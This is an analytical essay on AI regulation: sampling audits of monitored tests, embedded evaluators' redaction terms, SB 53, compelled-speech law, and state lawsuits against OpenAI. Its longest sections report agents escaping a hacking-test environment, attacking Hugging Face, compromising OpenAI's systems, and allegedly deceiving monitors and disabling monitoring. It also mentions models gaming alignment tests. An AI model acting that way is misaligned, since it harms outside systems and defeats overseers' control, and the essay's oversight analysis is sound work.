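An auditor can check figures like Larkmoor's by sampling. Suppose the company claims that somebody watched all 1,200 tests, but 400 went unwatched. An auditor who picks ten tests at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one that was unwatched. If only 12 went unwatched, that chance falls to about 10%, and the auditor would have to check about 265 tests to raise it to 95%. The auditor should draw the sample from computing bills or network records, because a list that Larkmoor supplies may leave out the worst tests.

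A regulator can demand records that a company would never show an auditor it had hired, and can read security details that should not be published. But regulators usually have few specialists and tend to get involved after an incident.

Evaluators who work inside the company can see more, but so far they do so on terms the company has agreed to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. But Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to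 review and sign off newer evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot doesn't offer that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and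 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The published terms for three of the evaluators differ in what the company may remove. METR's terms come from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Apollo's come from a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the restriction |
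|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; also anything learned only from staff, unless OpenAI formally attests to it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to attest |
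| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

The first big test of these terms had mixed results. METR freely published its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore see that the two disagree and that evidence is missing, but they can't judge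 who is right.

Redaction doesn't always matter this much. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Requiring a sentence like that in every report would add almost no work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI.

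A statute could turn these concessions into rights. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require that they also go to a regulator. It could also cap any delay at, say, 30 days and let the regulator decide disputed redactions. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks, and their engineers might speak less freely to an evaluator who reports to the state. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism if they want to be invited back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which reduces this pressure, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant further access.

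### How much detail to require

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes an approach in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. If that is the aim, a framework needs enough detail for an official to check it, and little more. Larkmoor should have to state what share of its tests ran under a monitor that could stop them, but it can choose whether that monitor is a person or software.

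This division also partly answers the complaint that detailed rules go out of date. A law requiring two engineers to watch each test would be outdated once software could watch better than they did, but a question about what share of tests were watched should last longer. The agency still needs the power to revise the definitions, because even that question will eventually become outdated.

Security is a stronger objection, because attackers can learn from Larkmoor's rewritten claim that one route to the internet remains open and that nobody is watching at night. The company could send both details to the regulator immediately and publish them after fixing the problem or after 90 days, whichever came first. Without a deadline, it could cite security indefinitely as a reason not to publish.

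Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Larkmoor could install an alarm that meets the definition but goes off so often that staff ignore it. Cotra notes a similar problem with companies' published alignment scores, since outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. Unannounced drills would help, because an inspector could stage an escape and see whether anyone responded.

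Precise wording also doesn't make a developer's commitments ambitious. ARI observes that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Larkmoor could promise to watch 10% of its tests and keep that promise. Publishing the figure would let hospitals and insurers avoid the company, but if they don't care, only a minimum standard will change what Larkmoor does at night.

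### Free-speech limits

A company can also object that the state is forcing it to speak. The leading AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta*.

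On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He reasoned that consumers could use the summaries to assess a model's quality. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later.

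Much depends on which constitutional test the judges apply. A July brief opposing xAI, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech and that the court should use the test from *Zauderer* (1985). That test generally lets a state require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much more sceptical when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

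Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in a November 2026 climate case, the same court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The reasoning may not carry over to AI, but a count of Larkmoor's unwatched tests looks much more like a disclosure of a company's own emissions, while an essay on the chance of catastrophe looks more like a forecast of financial risk.

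A requirement to disclose specific facts is easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge, but it may strengthen a company's trade secret objection. A drafter can reduce that risk by having companies send sensitive details only to the regulator. The drafter should also add a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one question.

### A checklist for judging a draft

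- Could someone with the developer's records prove each required statement false?
- Must the developer answer every question, even if the answer is "none" or "we don't know"?
- Does the statute or an agency define the key terms, including what counts as a test and as a violation?
- Does every result come with a date, a model version and a range of uncertainty?
- Who bears the cost of an ambiguous promise?
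- Must the developer announce a weaker commitment before relying on it?
- Can a developer use any protection for candour to excuse a deliberate lie or a known danger?
- Who can redact or delay an evaluator's report, for how long, and who sees the full version?
- If every developer chose the lowest target allowed, would the result be acceptable?

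## Testing both kinds of liability on one incident

An incident like Larkmoor's accident, but much larger, really happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In November, California sued OpenAI over both what it had said and what it had done. No court has ruled on any part of the case yet.

### The attack and its discovery

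OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could hack, in a research environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

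Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarises the state's account, in which about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and they took roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, an average of about five a minute.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR, which investigated independently, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

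OpenAI did not detect the attack on its own. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources. If that is true, the state's case is much stronger, because OpenAI would have had a chance to stop.

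### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but California said the attack fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because, as in Larkmoor's accident, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

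The law's exception for agents that deceive their developer might still have applied, since a regulator could have argued that hundreds of agents coordinating a cyberattack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and they may only have acted while nobody was looking. "Materially increased" is also vague enough that a developer could decide its own incident doesn't qualify.

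The state now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI may point out in court that this is in tension with the state's earlier view that the attack was not reportable. That shouldn't help the company much, because SB 53's threshold only determines which events a developer must report, and the law preserves other remedies.

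A reporting threshold set at catastrophe excludes near misses, the events a regulator can learn most from. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this by investigating, and SB 53 would probably have required reports of few of those incidents, if any. Aviation rules are stricter and require an American aircraft operator to notify investigators of a fire in flight even if everyone lands safely.

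Eighty reports would be too few to support the usual argument for a high threshold, which is that a low one would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The number will grow, though, as companies run more agents. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model had acted without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to prefer the narrower one.

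Even SB 1047 would have let the developer judge whether the risk had increased. A simpler trigger would be any time an agent gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission. A company could still fail to notice such an event, as OpenAI apparently did, but it would struggle to argue afterwards that the event didn't count.

### California's two claims

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the 31-page complaint in San Francisco on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. OpenAI does not appear to have filed a defence, so the defences in this table are predictions.

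| | Misleading assurances | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
| What the state must prove | OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them | OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares |
| What it can leave unproved | Intent to deceive, and that anyone relied on the statements or lost money | That OpenAI said anything false |
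| Main evidence pleaded | Assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments; weeks of missed warning signs; discovery by the victim | The attack itself; over 80 admitted losses of control; similar attacks on other organisations |
| Likely defences | The wording was general or true; customers didn't care about it | One company's loss is not a public injury; OpenAI has fixed the problem; the tests are useful |
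| Remedy sought | An order to stop, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and surrender of profits | An order to remove the danger |

The Unfair Competition Law belongs only partly in the first column, because it forbids unfair or unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI violated the law through "deficient safety procedures" and by testing a dangerous product without oversight, as well as by making misleading statements. Nuisance law gives the state no fine, but if the state can't prove deception, it can still seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law by arguing that the testing was itself an unfair or unlawful practice.

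### Whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading

The state says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". This is the state's wording, and the case will depend heavily on what OpenAI itself said. A promise of constant oversight would be testable, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be close to puffery.

Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. This helps the state because the framework is a detailed public document. The Unfair Competition Law can cover misleading statements in any document a company uses to reassure its customers, so a developer can be liable over a demanding public policy even if it gives the regulator a vaguer one. OpenAI therefore benefits less from having designated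 its vaguer *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53.

OpenAI will probably argue that people don't choose ChatGPT based on how the company runs its experiments. It may also argue that its safety documents contribute to a public debate, so the First Amendment protects them more strongly than it protects advertising. Nike tried a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after a Californian sued over its statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations in order to sell products. OpenAI's descriptions of its test environments look much like Nike's statements. But the California court split four to three, and the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question.

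The state also cites a discrepancy between the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported to investigators and the 27 it had disclosed publicly. Publishing only 27 was a half-truth if a reasonable reader would have taken them for the full list, but not if OpenAI presented them as examples. The two figures may also count different things, since "loss of control" has no settled definition and OpenAI may have published only the incidents it considered serious.

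### Whether the testing is a public nuisance

OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company does not interfere with a right that the public shares. The state's best answer is its allegation that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases holding health information. The state also argues more broadly that a future loss of control could put at risk almost any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. That broader claim makes the danger public but also more speculative, because the state can't say who is likely to be attacked or when.

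OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed. After the attack, it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. The state can reply by citing OpenAI's later disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures don't prove that another attack is coming, but they make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it has solved the problem.

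The usefulness of the tests may be a better defence, because judges weigh a nuisance's harm against its social value. The state objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from the models it experiments on. But a developer may have to do this to find out how dangerous a model could be without them, and it's better to find out before release. The state can accept this and still ask why OpenAI ran such tests in an environment that the models could leave. OpenAI will find that very hard to answer if the state proves that the company missed weeks of warnings.

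If the state wins, the judge must write an order that OpenAI can follow and a court can enforce. "Use adequate safeguards" wouldn't be precise enough. The order might specify which tests need complete isolation, who or what must monitor them, and how fast the monitor must be able to stop them. A legislature would need the same definitions for a good disclosure law, but the judge would have to write them with less technical help than a specialist agency has. An order to stop the tests would be simpler. The complaint notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and the company resumed it six days later.

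### What the penalties could add up to

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI owes at most $400,000. If the court instead counts each time a Californian saw a misleading assurance, a million views would bring the maximum to $5 billion. A judge is unlikely to award that much, but California courts have counted misleading communications this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

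So the state could collect far more for OpenAI's statements than for the attack, even though the attack seems worse. This gives the state a financial reason to emphasise deception and gives other developers a reason to publish less.

Hugging Face would get none of the penalties. It would get no restitution either, because restitution returns money to the people OpenAI improperly took it from, such as subscribers, and Hugging Face was a bystander. It would have to sue for its own losses.

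### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, though it may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities. If other labs have the same problem, that may even support the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

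The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI has been open about its conclusions but protective of its internal records. The lawsuit will probably give the state stronger means to obtain those records, which may be one reason the state sued only 47 days after serving a subpoena.

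OpenAI appears not to have filed a reply in court as of early December 2026. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, but announced no new step in the case. Fifteen states have also demanded that OpenAI explain the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

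### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI announced the attack, so the case concerns ChatGPT as the public uses it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides, addicted children and weakened its users' thinking, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. The state brings ten counts: four under its consumer protection law, two for negligence, two for strict product liability, one for fraud and one for public nuisance.

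Florida seeks more from OpenAI than California does. It is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, which treats a violation as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. It also seeks a permanent injunction, damages (including triple and punitive damages), and a jury trial.

The fraud count relies on two statements. The first, that safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission, is almost certainly puffery. The second, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", is more specific, although "helps" gives OpenAI some room to argue that it was true. Florida pleads that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers. "Should have known" may be enough for the consumer law's penalties but usually not for fraud, so the state will need evidence of what people at OpenAI actually believed.

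Florida names Sam Altman personally in every count except fraud. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and released GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. The case against him therefore depends mostly on his decisions, but it also includes the consumer-law deception count. Florida courts generally hold an individual liable on such a count only if he took a direct part in the conduct. California named no individual. Suing the chief executive is one way to hold him liable even if he leaves before the company pays, but Florida will have to distinguish what Altman did from what the company did under him.

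The false-statement and harm theories are more closely connected in Florida than in California. Florida alleges that people used ChatGPT because they believed it was safe, and that using it hurt them. If so, OpenAI's statements helped cause the harm. In California, Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack even if OpenAI had published nothing about testing. But causation also looks like the weakest part of Florida's case, because people made their own choices between ChatGPT's replies and the violence. In California, OpenAI has already acknowledged that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems.

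One of Florida's counts alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, contrary to federal privacy rules, and that this is an unfair practice under Florida law. This may be the easiest count to prove because it requires neither a false statement nor an injury, so nobody has to argue about what "safe" means or what caused a death. OpenAI can still dispute whether it actually knew that those children were using ChatGPT.

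### Three changes to the facts

The next table changes one fact at a time and assumes that the states could otherwise prove what they allege. For Florida, the changed fact in the last column is that ChatGPT hurt nobody.

| Claim | OpenAI had promised nothing specific | OpenAI had promised precisely and kept its promise | No outsider had been touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: misleading assurances | Mostly fails | Fails | Survives |
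| California: unsafe testing as an unfair or unlawful practice | Survives | Survives, but weaker | Doubtful |
| California: public nuisance | Survives | Survives, but weaker | Doubtful |
| California: breach of a published framework under SB 53 | Hard to prove | Fails | Survives |
| Hugging Face: a negligence suit of its own | Survives | Survives, but weaker | Fails |
| Florida: deception and fraud | Mostly fail | Fail | Deception probably survives; fraud fails |
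| Florida: negligence and product liability | Survive | Survive | Fail |

Suppose OpenAI had made no specific promises and had said only that it cared deeply about safe research. California would lose most of its deception claim, though it could still argue that disclosing only 27 of 80 incidents was a half-truth. The nuisance claim would be unaffected, since the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would also avoid the penalties that depend on how many people saw its assurances, and those penalties could be most of the money at stake.

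Suppose OpenAI had truthfully written, "We test hacking skills with safeguards removed. Software checks each run within 24 hours. We have not shown that a model can't escape." The deception claim would fail, and anyone who read the statement would have known more about the danger than the public knew in June. But Hugging Face could still argue that a reasonable developer would have checked sooner than 24 hours, and the statement's last sentence would help prove that OpenAI had foreseen an escape. Good checks would somewhat weaken the nuisance claim. If the checks were poor, keeping the promise to run them within 24 hours would hardly help OpenAI, because a company cannot decide for itself how much danger its neighbours must accept.

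Suppose OpenAI had made the same assurances, with the same gaps in monitoring, but every agent had stayed inside its systems. California's deception claim would be as strong as it is now, because the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Hugging Face would have nothing to sue over. The nuisance claim would depend on persuading a judge that an attack on the public was close. The state would cite the 80 contained incidents as warnings of such an attack, while OpenAI would cite them as evidence that its containment worked.

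Without a victim outside the company, the state might never have brought even the deception claim. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and California opened its formal investigation afterwards. Otherwise, someone inside the company would have had to notice the problem and report it.

Part of the actual incident resembled this third version. California alleges that a swarm of agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A safety researcher might reasonably find that more alarming than the loss of five datasets. But if this had been the only incident, no outsider could have sued for damages, and SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.
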